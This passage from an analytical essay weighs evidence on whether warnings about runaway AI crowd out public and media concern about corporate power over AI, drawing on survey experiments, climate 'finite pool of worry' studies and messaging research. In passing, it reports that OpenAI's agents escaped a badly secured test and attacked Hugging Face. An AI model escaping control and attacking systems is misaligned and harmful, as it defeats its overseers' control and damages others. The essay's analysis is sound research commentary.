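The 600 additional stories about AI also took space or reporters' time from something, but that could have been sport or trade policy.

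### Shares that must add up

Shares of coverage always add up to 100 percent, so when one rises, at least one other has to fall. This produces negative correlations even if no issue has any influence on another. Suppose three issues make up all coverage and are interchangeable, meaning that each share has the same variance *v* and each pair of shares has the same covariance *k*. The sum of the shares never changes, so its variance is zero:

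3*v* + 6*k* = 0

So *k* = −*v*/2, and the correlation between any two shares, *k*/*v*, is −0.5. Someone could fill three columns with random numbers, convert each row into percentages and find what looks like strong competition between the columns.

Because shares of attention must add up to 100%, the shares of any two of *n* interchangeable issues have an automatic correlation of −1/(*n* − 1). With two issues it is −1, so a study that divides all AI coverage into "safety" and "corporate power" can't test for displacement, because one share must fall whenever the other rises. With ten issues it is only about −0.11, so this constraint alone would not explain a correlation of −0.5 between two of them.

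A researcher can avoid the problem by counting stories instead, but counts can hide competition. Months with a lot of AI news tend to have more stories about both safety and corporate power, which makes the correlation positive even if coverage of each issue reduces coverage of the other. This is one reason to be careful with the Swedish result. It helps to report both measures and compare each with what would happen if the issues had no effect on one another.

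### Surveys that force a choice

Much of the evidence on public attention comes from surveys that ask people to name the most important problem facing the country. In the German survey that Camargo and colleagues used, people could name only one problem. In Eurobarometer, the European Union's survey, they could choose two from a list of about 16, according to Policy Network.

Asking people to name the most important problem can make concern about an issue appear to fall when it hasn't. A woman might rate her concern about corporate power at 8 out of 10 and her concern about AI safety at 7. After the hospital break-in, the ratings rise to 9 and 10, so her answer changes from corporate power to safety. The poll then counts one fewer person naming corporate power, even though her concern about it has increased.

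Peng and Zhu's finding that issues mainly compete comes from this kind of question, so the format could account for some of it. Zhu had answered an earlier version of this objection by citing surveys that let people name as many issues as they liked. People still named no more than four or five on average, which suggests that the limit isn't only an effect of the question. But those four or five could include both corporate power and AI safety. People may also care about more problems than they can recall in an interview.

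Concerns about AI safety and about corporate power over AI may both rank too low on most people's lists to appear in polls at all, and a polling company that codes every such answer as "technology" could not tell them apart. To test whether concern about one reduces concern about the other, as the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis predicts, a survey has to ask people to rate each separately.

### Two topics, or two frames of one topic?

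The theory's prediction depends on whether safety and corporate power are separate topics or two ways of covering one topic. If they are separate, each competes with everything else in the news. Suppose outlets publish a fixed total of 20,000 stories a month on all subjects, and safety stories rise from 100 to 500. If coverage of every other subject shrinks in proportion to its size, corporate power, with 200 of the other 19,900 stories, loses about four.

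If editors instead treat AI as one topic and allow it 1,000 stories a month, the 400 additional safety stories have to replace some of the other 900 stories about AI. Corporate power's proportional share of that loss is about 89 stories. Two concerns should therefore compete much more when they share a small allotment. After a dramatic event like a break-in, though, editors would probably expand the allotment, which would reduce the loss.

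Frames also compete inside a single story, where a reporter has one headline and a few paragraphs to explain what went wrong. Hilgartner and Bosk expected competition for attention to produce a series of definitions of a problem, each replacing the last.

The closest test comes from South Korea, where the Sewol ferry sank on 16 April 2014 and more than 300 people died. The public blamed the government for a botched rescue. Attention then spread to the ferry's owner, Yu Byung-eun, and politicians and campaigners suspected the government of using him as a scapegoat. Jang and Park followed online news, Twitter and blogs for 122 days to see whether attention to Yu drew attention away from the government.

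The government got less coverage on days when Yu got more. In online news as a whole, each additional standard deviation of coverage of Yu was associated with 0.29 standard deviations less coverage of the government (a standardised coefficient of −0.29). The coefficient was −0.36 on Twitter and −0.25 on blogs. The pattern was at least as strong in two liberal newspapers (−0.42 and −0.38) as in two conservative ones (−0.28 and −0.37), so if attention did move from the government to Yu, it did so even in papers that had no wish to protect a conservative government.

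This looks a lot like the choice between blaming a rogue AI agent and blaming the company that made it, but the evidence has weaknesses. Jang and Park's hypothesis is about the daily number of articles, yet they graph proportions. If their analysis also used proportions, more stories about Yu would lower the government's percentage even if the number of stories about the government stayed the same. Coverage of Yu jumped when he was found dead, so a few unusual days may explain much of the result. Jang and Park also counted mentions, and an article can mention someone without blaming them.

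The two targets in the Sewol case were also easier to separate than an AI agent and its maker, because the owner's management of the ferry and the government's rescue were different failures. When an agent escapes from a badly secured test, its behaviour and the company's carelessness are parts of the same failure, so a reporter who explains one will often have to explain the other.

The recession in Zhu's study may therefore be the better guide to some AI stories. News about the war made people worry about the economy because reporters connected the two. News about dangerous agents could also increase concern about corporate power if reporters say who ran the test and who was supposed to supervise it. If they report only that a machine turned on its makers, the theory gives no reason to expect that increase.

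After an incident, the numbers of articles mentioning safety and corporate power could both rise even while the two explanations compete within those articles. To detect that competition, a researcher would have to record whom each article blames and what remedy it proposes, as well as which subjects it mentions.

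## Does fear of one danger reduce concern about another?

According to the finite pool of worry hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so someone who worries more about one danger worries less about others. If this is true of AI, a reader who is frightened by an article about runaway agents will then care less about the power of AI companies, even if the newspaper has room to cover both thoroughly. Researchers have tested the hypothesis mainly on climate change. In 2024 two political scientists in Zurich tested a version of it on AI, but they asked about present harms, not corporate power.

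### Where the idea came from

The Association for Psychological Science credits the term to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who argued in 1991 that people have limited emotional resources and so prefer to spread powerful events out over time. Elke Weber, a psychologist who studies how people judge risks, applied the idea to the environment. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), she warned that frightening people about global warming might make them less concerned about other risks. She advised scientists and policymakers to consider all the risks they want the public to keep in mind.

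Her main evidence was an experiment in which Hansen and colleagues gave Argentine farmers two versions of the same planning exercise. The farmers decided which crops to plant and how to grow them, then rated from 0 to 10 how worried they were about politics, the weather and climate, the cost of supplies and the price of the harvest. The second version added a forecast of bad growing conditions from La Niña. After receiving the forecast, the farmers worried more about the climate but less about politics, although nothing in politics had changed.

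Within each version, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47. Weber took this as a further sign that worry is finite. The correlations are weaker evidence than the fall in political worry, because farmers face different threats. One who farms dry land has more reason to fear the weather, and one who exports most of his harvest has more reason to fear a new tax. These differences would produce a negative correlation even if farmers' capacity for worry were unlimited. The fall in political worry isn't conclusive either, because some of it could have come from answering the same question again. Weber describes no group that did the exercise twice without a forecast.

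The other early evidence came from real crises. Weber thought that Americans' fear of terrorism after 11 September 2001 seemed to have reduced their concern about the environment and civil liberties. Later researchers reported that concern about climate change fell during the recession that began in 2008. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, people became more anxious about nuclear accidents and less anxious about global warming and even chemical food additives. These are all before-and-after comparisons, so they can't show how worried people would have been without the crisis.

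### The pandemic as a test

Covid-19 gave researchers a better opportunity to test this, because almost everyone acquired a large new worry within a few weeks. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Whitmarsh was among the researchers who had found that concern about climate change fell in the recession.

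This time, concern about climate change barely moved. Three of the four questions about how serious climate change is showed no significant difference. On the fourth, about its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Belief that climate change is real and caused by people rose very slightly. Even in lockdown, 55 percent of respondents called climate change the bigger threat to the future of the world, against 33 percent for Covid. When asked about the United Kingdom, 42 percent chose climate change and 43 percent Covid.

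Other events between the two surveys might have hidden a trade-off. Young people went on strike over the climate, Australia had severe bushfires, and the British government legally committed to net-zero emissions. If these raised concern by as much as Covid lowered it, the effects would have cancelled out. Evensen and colleagues doubted this, since Covid affected people's lives far more directly, and people who had heard about the strikes and fires changed their views no more than people who hadn't. They suggested instead that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. If so, climate change would be a poor guide to AI, which people have been arguing about for a much shorter time and may have less settled views on.

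Judging a problem to be serious also differs slightly from worrying about it. *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry' for climate change?* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2022) used a panel of 7,998 Norwegians who reported how worried they were about climate change in January 2020 and again in January 2021. Their worry fell slightly, mostly among people born before 1980. In the full samples for each year, which include people who answered only once, the average fell from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale.

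Gregersen and colleagues also asked 2,065 of these people whether they worried about catching the virus or about a relative catching it. Neither fear was significantly related to the change in a person's climate worry. So although the small drop in Norwegians' climate worry fits the hypothesis, fear of infection probably didn't cause it. The test had two weaknesses. Few respondents were very afraid of catching the virus, so there was not much new worry to displace worry about the climate. The two questions also left out lost jobs and closed schools, which may have troubled people more.

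*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. As people became more worried about Covid and paid more attention to it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not become less worried about it. A large American survey that followed the same people over time gave the same result. The 2023 study provides some of the best evidence against the finite pool of worry, and Weber, a leading proponent of that hypothesis, was one of the researchers.

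An earlier conference poster from the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. It reported that when a person's worry about Covid went up, their worry about climate change tended to go up too. Sisco and colleagues summed this up as "worry begets worry". Psychologists call this spread of feeling from one threat to others affect generalisation. People's belief that the two problems were related accounted for only part of the pattern.

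Sisco and colleagues tracked changes within the same person, which matters because a comparison between people can't refute the hypothesis. *Risk Perception of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* makes such a comparison, and reports that people who were more emotionally affected by the pandemic also saw greater risks from climate change. But suppose Anna has 12 points of worry and Ben has 6, and each splits them equally between two dangers. A scare about the first danger then moves Anna from 6 and 6 to 8 and 4, and Ben from 3 and 3 to 4 and 2. Both now worry more about the first danger and less about the second, but Anna still worries more than Ben about each, so the two worries remain positively correlated.

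Even when two worries change together in the same person, one may not have caused the other. Someone who loses their job may become gloomier about everything, including the virus and the climate. To find out whether one worry affects another, researchers have to raise the first worry in a randomly chosen group of people, as the AI experiments tried to do.

### Attention fell more than worry

Attention to climate change fell sharply during the pandemic. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, examined the links that Americans shared on Facebook. Before 24 March 2020, links about climate change made up 0.25 percent of the total on a typical day. From then until early August, they made up 0.05 percent, a fall of 80 percent. The number of climate links also fell, so the drop in share was not only due to more links about other topics.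 Sharing rose again in the autumn during record wildfires, most of all in the western states, then dropped back.

Evensen and colleagues found a similar fall in the share of tweets about climate change on British Twitter, from 0.145 percent to 0.064 percent. They had data only on the share, but the number of climate tweets must also have fallen unless total tweeting more than doubled. During the same period, people in their survey said climate change was about as serious as before.

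Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh of Stony Brook University read the evidence from Twitter differently. Their paper, *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, studied tweets from 2019 to 2021 and linked higher numbers of Covid cases and deaths to fewer tweets about the climate. The remaining climate tweets also expressed less fear and anger, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change*. A later analysis of nearly 24 million tweets, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets*, also found a decline in fear and anxiety. The researchers argue that worry itself fell, because if people had only stopped talking about the climate, those who kept tweeting about it should have sounded as frightened as before.

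This is a fair point, but the tweets may have come from different people. If the most anxious users switched to the virus while scientists and energy companies kept posting about the climate, the average climate tweet would become calmer without anybody worrying less. Surveys that question the same people twice avoid this problem. I would expect them to show any real collapse in worry, but in Norway worry fell only slightly, if at all.

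So people can pay much less attention to a danger and still say it worries them as much as ever. If a survey found that people were still worried about corporate power during an AI safety scare, that would be weak evidence that they were still reading about corporate power or discussing it.

### Three experiments on AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about what AI is already doing. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all:

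- Study 1, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 Americans.
- Study 2, on 21 May 2024, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the United Kingdom.
- Study 3, on 13 June 2024, had 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi recruited everyone through Prolific, a website where people complete surveys for researchers, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

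One group of participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. A second group read five about AI's immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and introductions to read like the New York Times.

All participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated AI's capability, or how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed up how probable an outcome was with how bad it would be. In Study 2, participants instead rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three ratings.

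Participants saw existential and immediate risks as distinct. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, separated the two. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. The similar impact ratings may seem odd, since extinction would be worse than biased software. Perhaps people who doubt that something will happen find it hard to imagine how bad it would be, or perhaps they thought "significant" described both.

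The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines on the outcomes related to distraction. A positive number means that people who read these headlines gave higher ratings than people who read none.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
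| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The P-value is the probability of an effect at least this large, in either direction, if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. If all 69 effects were zero, about three would have a P-value below 0.05 by chance, and the adjusted P-value allows for this.

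The capability results count against the strict form of the hypothesis, in which worry about AI is a fixed sum divided between existential and immediate risks. If that were true, the 0.25-point rise in the rating for existential risks in Study 3 would require a fall of about 0.25 for immediate risks, but that rating rose by 0.12. After adjustment for multiple tests, the 0.12 increase could be due to chance, but it is still very hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.25. In Study 1 both ratings rose, and both increases remained statistically significant after the adjustment.

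People who became more afraid of AI in general could still have become less afraid of something outside AI, such as inflation, and neither rating would have measured that.

### The fall in Study 2

In Study 2, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The adjusted P-value of 0.051 is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, but that is no reason to ignore the result, since the cut-off is only a convention. The evidence for this fall is also stronger than that for the rise of 0.36 in likelihood in the same study.

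Study 3 did not repeat the fall, and its figures give a range of plausible effects. A P-value of 0.45 means that the estimate of 0.11 was about 0.755 standard errors away from zero, which gives the standard error:

0.11 / 0.755 ≈ 0.146

The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate:

0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146 ≈ −0.18 to 0.40

At the usual level of confidence, Study 3 rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but not a smaller one. The average would fall by 0.2 points if one reader in five lowered their rating by one point and nobody else changed theirs. The same calculation gives an interval of about −0.18 to 0.32 for likelihood, and about −0.11 to 0.39 for capability on the ten-point scale.

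The fall in Study 2 lies well outside Study 3's interval, so the two results conflict. Study 2's unadjusted P-value was below 0.005, so its standard error can't have been much above 0.15. The two estimates differ by 0.53, roughly two and a half times the standard error of the difference. Chance would produce a gap that large in about one in a hundred pairs of studies. The gap is less surprising than that suggests, because this pair conflicts more than any other in the table, and the largest of many gaps will tend to be big. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives an average change of about −0.15, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.05.

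Differences between the studies might explain the gap. Half of the participants in Study 2 lived in the United Kingdom. Study 2 participants also rated only one randomly chosen statement for each kind of risk, while those in Study 3 rated every statement. Reading about extinction may also have changed how people used the scale. If 10 now means the end of humanity, a reader may rate a biased hiring program 6 instead of 7 while minding it as much as before. But no one has tested these explanations, and there is no sign in Study 3 that people used the scale differently.

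Hoes and Gilardi say in their title that existential risk narratives "do not distract", but in their results section they say only that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. The second claim is right, because the experiments make a large immediate loss of concern unlikely but don't rule out a small drop in how serious people think present harms would be.

### How far the result reaches

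Reading five headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability for existential harm, measured immediately afterwards, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. A small increase in one worry can't be expected to displace much of another. If the headlines raised ratings of the likelihood and impact of existential risk by 0.3 points, and ratings of immediate risks fell by half as much, the fall would be 0.15 points, which Study 3 was not precise enough to detect. Someone who reads such headlines every morning for a year might lose more of their concern about immediate risks, or might stop noticing the headlines.

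Many people in the control group had probably already heard the 2023 warnings about extinction and the replies to them. The experiment therefore measures the effect of five more headlines, whereas displacement is defined by comparing a world with the debate to a world without it. If the debate had already reduced people's concern for present harms, it could have done so equally in every group.

The 2024 results date from two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Weber argued that people react less strongly to dangers they know only from descriptions than to dangers they have experienced. In early 2024, most people could only read predictions about AI escaping its makers' control. Reports of a real escape might frighten readers more, which would draw more on the finite pool of worry. They might also make readers worry about the companies that let it happen. Neither effect follows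 from the 2024 results.

Ratings are also a lenient test, because people can give every danger a 10. Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank the risks, asked them to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, and in Study 2 measured support for AI policies. They based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings, the outcomes they kept in Study 3. A ranking is closer to the choice a busy person or government has to make. But as with the polls that allow only one answer, a fall in rank wouldn't prove that anyone cared less about that danger.

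Support for policies could change even when worry does not. *Credible Threat*, a study of American attitudes to the coronavirus and climate change, included an experiment that prompted people to think about one or the other. As Gregersen and colleagues describe it, people tended to support policies against whichever threat they were thinking about. The researchers took this as evidence for a finite pool of worry, but I would call it evidence about attention. A voter may worry equally about unsafe AI and monopolies all year, yet support whichever bill deals with the one in that morning's news.

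Hoes and Gilardi studied present harms in general rather than corporate power specifically, which is the most important gap for the distraction argument. They list the immediate risks that worried people most as ethical issues, bias, misinformation and job losses. A person can be very worried about all of these without having a view on whether AI companies are too powerful. Study 2 measured the "perceived power of AI", but this is the power people attribute to the technology, not to its owners.

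Warnings about extinction could affect concern about corporate power differently from concern about bias or job losses. Articles about extinction often quote the heads of AI companies, which might remind readers how much those few people decide. The articles might also make the companies look like responsible guardians, or leave them out of the story. Luccioni and LaCroix fear that readers will blame the machine instead of the company, but ratings of how likely or how bad a harm is don't measure whom people blame for it.

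Nor can anyone simply turn the result around to answer the reverse claim. The group that read about immediate risks offers a partial comparison, but no group read specifically about the power of AI companies. The two kinds of message also differ in a way that matters. A headline about extinction gives no reason to think that biased software is harmless. A story about corporate power sometimes does give a reason to dismiss extinction, because it presents the warning as a sales pitch. Even someone with an unlimited capacity for worry could read that story and become less afraid. (Whether such messages win support for safety rules is a question for research on persuasion.)

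### Complementary worries and limited institutions

On one reading of this evidence, worries about AI are complements, so an increase in one tends to raise the others or at least doesn't reduce them. Someone who learns that AI might escape human control also learns that it is powerful and that its makers don't fully understand it, and both are reasons to trust it less with a mortgage application. This reading fits Study 1, where both capability ratings rose, and the finding that climate worry tends to rise with worry about Covid. AI's dangers have more in common with one another than Covid has with climate change, so worry ought to spread between them more easily.

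Attention to one issue might also spread to related issues. In the 2020 poster, tweets and news about Covid coincided with less attention to climate change and terrorism but more attention to the economy and unemployment, which the pandemic affected. Zhu had found a similar pattern with war news and the recession. Corporate power could gain attention in the same way if people see it as part of the safety issue.

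Emma Hoes was modest about the results in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense" of alertness to present problems. The word "automatically" leaves open that such discussion may reduce alertness in some places and not in others.

The other reading is that displacement could still happen in newsrooms, legislatures and foundations, which experiments on individuals can't rule out. The pandemic gives this some support. The amount people shared about climate change on American Facebook fell by four-fifths, while surveys found that worry about it held up. Losing that much press coverage would matter to an advocate for antitrust enforcement even if polls showed that the public still agreed with her.

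But public worry does put some pressure on institutions. Politicians who hear from voters about both dangers have a reason to hold more hearings, and donors who become alarmed about AI may increase their total giving. If worry about one danger raises worry about the other, safety warnings could make the public more receptive to campaigns against corporate power, which would offset some of the competition for space and money. The size of that offset depends on how easily each institution can expand, which survey ratings don't measure.

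People who worry about AI in general could still neglect one of its dangers because of what Weber calls single action bias. People who are worried about a risk tend to take one step against it and are then much less likely to take another, even when further steps would help. She reports examples ranging from medical diagnosis to farmers adapting to climate change. Suppose a senator is troubled by AI in general and votes for a law requiring companies to test their models for dangerous abilities. If the vote relieves his unease, he may feel less need to take up an antitrust bill the following year, although he never decided that monopolies mattered less. The same could happen if the antitrust bill came first.

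## Do messages about corporate power help or hurt support for safety rules?

Researchers have tested messages for campaigners who want governments to regulate AI. Some of these researchers now advise talking about corporations and billionaires and saying little about runaway machines. That might help safety rules, because people who are angry at the companies may vote to restrain them. It might also draw attention away from safety, because the public would hear less about losing control of AI. Most of the tests measure which message people find more convincing, so they don't show whether the advice helps or hurts support for safety rules.

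### Persuasion and displacement

Suppose that, among people who read no message, 50 percent support a law requiring companies to test AI models for dangerous abilities. Support rises to 60 percent among people who read a message about corporate power and to 55 percent among people who read one about loss of control. The corporate power message is more persuasive, and it hasn't displaced support for the law. It would do harm only if it pushed support below 50 percent.

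Support for a rule can also rise while concern about the danger falls. Someone who reads that AI companies are greedy may back the testing law but also decide that warnings about loss of control are a sales pitch. A poll about the law would count this reader as a gain for safety. The harm would come later, when the new regulator chooses what to test for and few voters care whether it looks for models that evade supervision. A study therefore has to measure both support for the rule and concern about the danger.

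### An experiment that would test the reverse claim

Hoes and Gilardi showed people headlines about extinction and asked about present harms. To test the reverse claim, researchers would show a randomly chosen group a message about corporate power and ask how worried they are about losing control of AI. Two groups would not be enough, though, because the reverse claim also predicts that people will discount warnings they hear afterwards. That takes four groups. The figures below are invented averages on a ten-point scale of concern about loss of control:

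| | No warning | Warning about loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| No message about companies | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Message about companies | 5.0 | 5.3 |

In this example, the message about companies has no effect by itself, since concern is 5.0 with or without it. But the warning adds 0.8 points among people who have not read the message and only 0.3 among those who have. The message therefore reduces the warning's effect by more than half, which an experiment with only the left-hand column would have missed.

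Researchers should test two versions of the message about companies. One would describe market power and lobbying, and the other would add that safety warnings are a ploy. Only the second gives readers a reason to disbelieve the warning. Some readers should get the warning from a chief executive and others from an academic. If readers discount only the executive's warning, they are being careful about whom they trust. If they discount the academic's too, that would be much stronger evidence that messages about corporate power hurt support for safety rules. Researchers should also repeat the questions some weeks later to see whether any effect lasts.

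A small effect would take a lot of people to find. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the number needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2.5 / 0.2)² ≈ 2,450

A study needs twice as many people per group to detect a 0.2-point loss in the warning's effect, because it has to compare two differences, each with its own error. Four groups would need nearly 20,000 people, compared with 10,800 in all three of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments combined. Detecting a loss as large as the 0.5 points in the table would take only about 800 people per group.

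Two large studies, one American and one British, come close to this design in places.

### A message about corporations, with no published result

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on three online survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. FrameWorks is a non-profit that advises advocates on how to talk about social problems, and it wants open, closely regulated AI that serves the public interest. It published its main brief in March 2026 and a supplement on methods in May, but ran the surveys between July 2022 and March 2023. The last survey ended in the month of the pause letter, so participants had heard little of the dispute that followed.

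In the third survey, 3,379 people read either one of 14 short messages or nothing. One message, "Rigged system—corporations", described big corporations as a monopoly that controls AI and can raise its profits "while ignoring the harms it can cause in society". It asked readers to help hold the corporations accountable. Another version blamed the wealthy and powerful in general. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that reducing the potential harms of AI should be "an urgent priority for the government".

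The FrameWorks study follows half of the design above. It assigned messages at random, and a fall in urgency would have been some evidence against the idea that anger at companies helps safety. But "potential harms" could mean a biased hiring program or a machine that nobody can stop, and FrameWorks didn't ask about fear of losing control. Its other questions were mostly about bias. The the closest items to loss of control were statements such as "AI can do everything it needs without humans", which FrameWorks scored as misconceptions. A participant who was worried about unsupervised agents might have agreed with that statement and been counted as misinformed.

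FrameWorks reports no result for either rigged-system message in its appendix of survey results or in the main brief. In the brief, FrameWorks recommends presenting AI as an issue of social power, but the evidence it cites is a set of interviews. The appendix is meant to support the brief's recommendations, so FrameWorks would probably have reported a clear gain from the corporate message. The most likely explanation is that the message made little difference to people's answers, though FrameWorks doesn't say so.

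A weak result would not mean much, because the groups were small. If the 3,379 people were divided evenly, each of the 15 groups had about 225. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, the comparison between one message and no message would have a margin of error of nearly five points. The study could easily have missed a real effect of three or four points in either direction.

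A related message that mentioned power did better. It told people that AI "echoes" society's biases and the interests of people in positions of power, and it raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5 percent over the control group, a statistically significant increase. The version that mentioned only society's biases raised agreement by 1.75 percent. So mentioning power can make people take a harm more seriously, but the harm here was bias, and the message did not single out companies.

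The recommendation on power draws on interviews with 50 people in August 2024. Interviewers asked people about AI, showed them a message and asked again. One message said that powerful corporations control the development of AI. According to FrameWorks, messages about systems of power helped people think of remedies such as data transparency and better regulation of the industry. But FrameWorks describes no comparison group, and people who have just spent several minutes discussing AI may think of regulation without the message.

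By August 2026 the claim had become stronger. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for advocates, states that presenting AI as an issue of power "increases support for regulation and oversight", and gives no figures. The interviews show only that some people brought up regulation after seeing such a message. The advice may still be good, but FrameWorks hasn't published a survey result that shows it.

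### Reassuring people about runaway AI

FrameWorks saw some messages reduce fear of losing control and regards this as a success. In its interviews and focus groups, it told people that AI finds patterns in data and isn't aware or conscious as humans are. Participants who had said that AI might one day "take over" seemed reassured. In focus groups with 36 people in August 2023, examples of bias in health insurance, policing and child welfare moved the conversation from AI as an existential threat to preventing harm. The toolkit describes its whole strategy as one that "redirects attention away from fear and hype".

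Of these results, the focus groups look most like the displacement that safety advocates worry about, and FrameWorks was trying to produce it. But messages about the nature of AI and about bias caused the shift, and those about corporate power played no part. The shift may also have been only in what people discussed, since participants given an example about policing will talk about policing but may remain as afraid of runaway AI as before.

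In the one randomised result of this kind, survey participants who read about the people who design, test and interpret AI agreed less that AI doesn't need humans to function, by about 4 percent with one version of the message and 6 percent with another. Luccioni and LaCroix fear that talk of autonomous machines hides the people responsible for them. This result shows an effect in the other direction, since drawing attention to the people made AI seem slightly less autonomous. But that is a belief about how AI works, and someone can hold it and still fear what the people in charge might release.

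The argument that people could lose control of AI doesn't depend on AI being conscious. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, whether or not they were aware of anything. FrameWorks would say that it is correcting a mistake, since people who fear a conscious machine fear something that doesn't exist. It has a point about consciousness, but a person who stops worrying about AI because it isn't conscious is no safer.

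### Billionaires against business

The most striking poll result in favour of talking about corporate power comes from Britain. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) analyses a YouGov survey of 2,911 adults from November and December 2025. Daniel Stone runs Diffusion.Au, which did the research with CPS Insights. The Minderoo Foundation paid for it and, according to Stone, had no say in the design or conclusions. Stone has a policy to promote, an independent regulator that can halt risky AI systems, and he advises campaigners to cast "a handful of US tech billionaires" as the villain.

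Respondents chose between two statements. One called for reining in the "unchecked power of the billionaires and wealthy corporations" that use technologies like AI for their own ends. The other called for encouraging the businesses, engineers and scientists behind such technologies, because they benefit the economy and national security. The first statement won by 63.5 percent to 27.1. It was chosen by 90 percent of Green voters, 62 percent of Labour voters and 55 percent of people who back Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. Conservatives split almost evenly, 47 to 49. Stone refers to *US* tech billionaires in the recommendations, but the first statement didn't mention the United States.

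The poll asked people to side either against the billionaires or with the industry, so nobody had to choose between corporate power and safety. Someone whose only worry was runaway AI would probably have sided against the billionaires too. The 63.5 percent may therefore include many of the people safety advocates fear losing, and the poll can't show whether the wording drew them towards safety or away from it.

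The statement about billionaires came in two versions. In one, they were using AI to make fortunes at the expense of jobs and wages. In the other, they were using it to take over too many aspects of people's lives and the country. Stone writes that the takeover version did slightly better among the most populist respondents, but his chart shows the reverse. Among the group he calls Alarmed Populists, 91 percent chose the wealth version and 85 percent chose the takeover version. Weighting his six groups by size gives about 64 percent for both versions. People seem as ready to object to billionaires who seek control as to billionaires who seek money, which is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants to connect concerns about corporate power and AI safety. But the statement was about control by people, and it did not mention that the billionaires might lose control of the AI.

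A separate question found even more support for safety laws. It offered these options:

- Strong laws should force companies to make AI "safe and secure", because voluntary guidelines aren't enough (85 percent).
- People should trust companies to innovate responsibly, and government should not get in the way with more rules (10 percent).

This question combines safety and corporate power. A respondent could choose strong laws because they fear the technology or because they distrust the companies, and "safe and secure" could refer to anything from a leaked password to a catastrophe. The result suggests that people can distrust companies and want safety rules at the same time, but it doesn't show that either attitude caused the other.

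Stone had a good reason to use pairs of statements, because people tend to agree with any single statement a pollster reads out. But each percentage then depends on the other statement in the pair. If the alternative had been "make sure that people stay in control of advanced AI", the share choosing to rein in billionaires might have been far lower, even if everyone's opinions were the same.

Stone understates the appeal of safety laws when he calls the attack on billionaires the only frame he tested that bridges the divide between Green and Reform voters. The two groups he considers most likely to switch parties are the Alarmed Populists, who lean towards Reform, and the Pragmatic Sceptics, who lean towards the Greens. Support for strong laws is 96 percent in one and 94 percent in the other. On these figures, a campaign for safety rules could reach both groups without mentioning billionaires.

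Of Stone's six groups, the Alarmed Populists are the most hostile to billionaires and the most likely to describe AI in terms of science fiction and robots running the world. So the two worries often occur in the same people, which suggests that the public isn't split into rival camps, one for each danger. As with worry about Covid and the climate, this overlap can't rule out a trade-off.

None of this support is very strong. When Stone's respondents named the issues that mattered most to them, a low single-digit percentage named AI, compared with 29 percent for the cost of living. A government could therefore ignore the 85 percent who want stronger laws and lose few votes.

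### What happened when Stone varied the wording

Stone did randomise one message related to power. He asked a third of the sample how important it was for Britain to develop its own AI capabilities. Another third saw the same question with the words "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" added, and the rest saw it with a reference to beating China. In the first group, 53 percent said it was extremely or very important. Mentioning the United States raised this to 63 percent, and mentioning China raised it to 55 percent.

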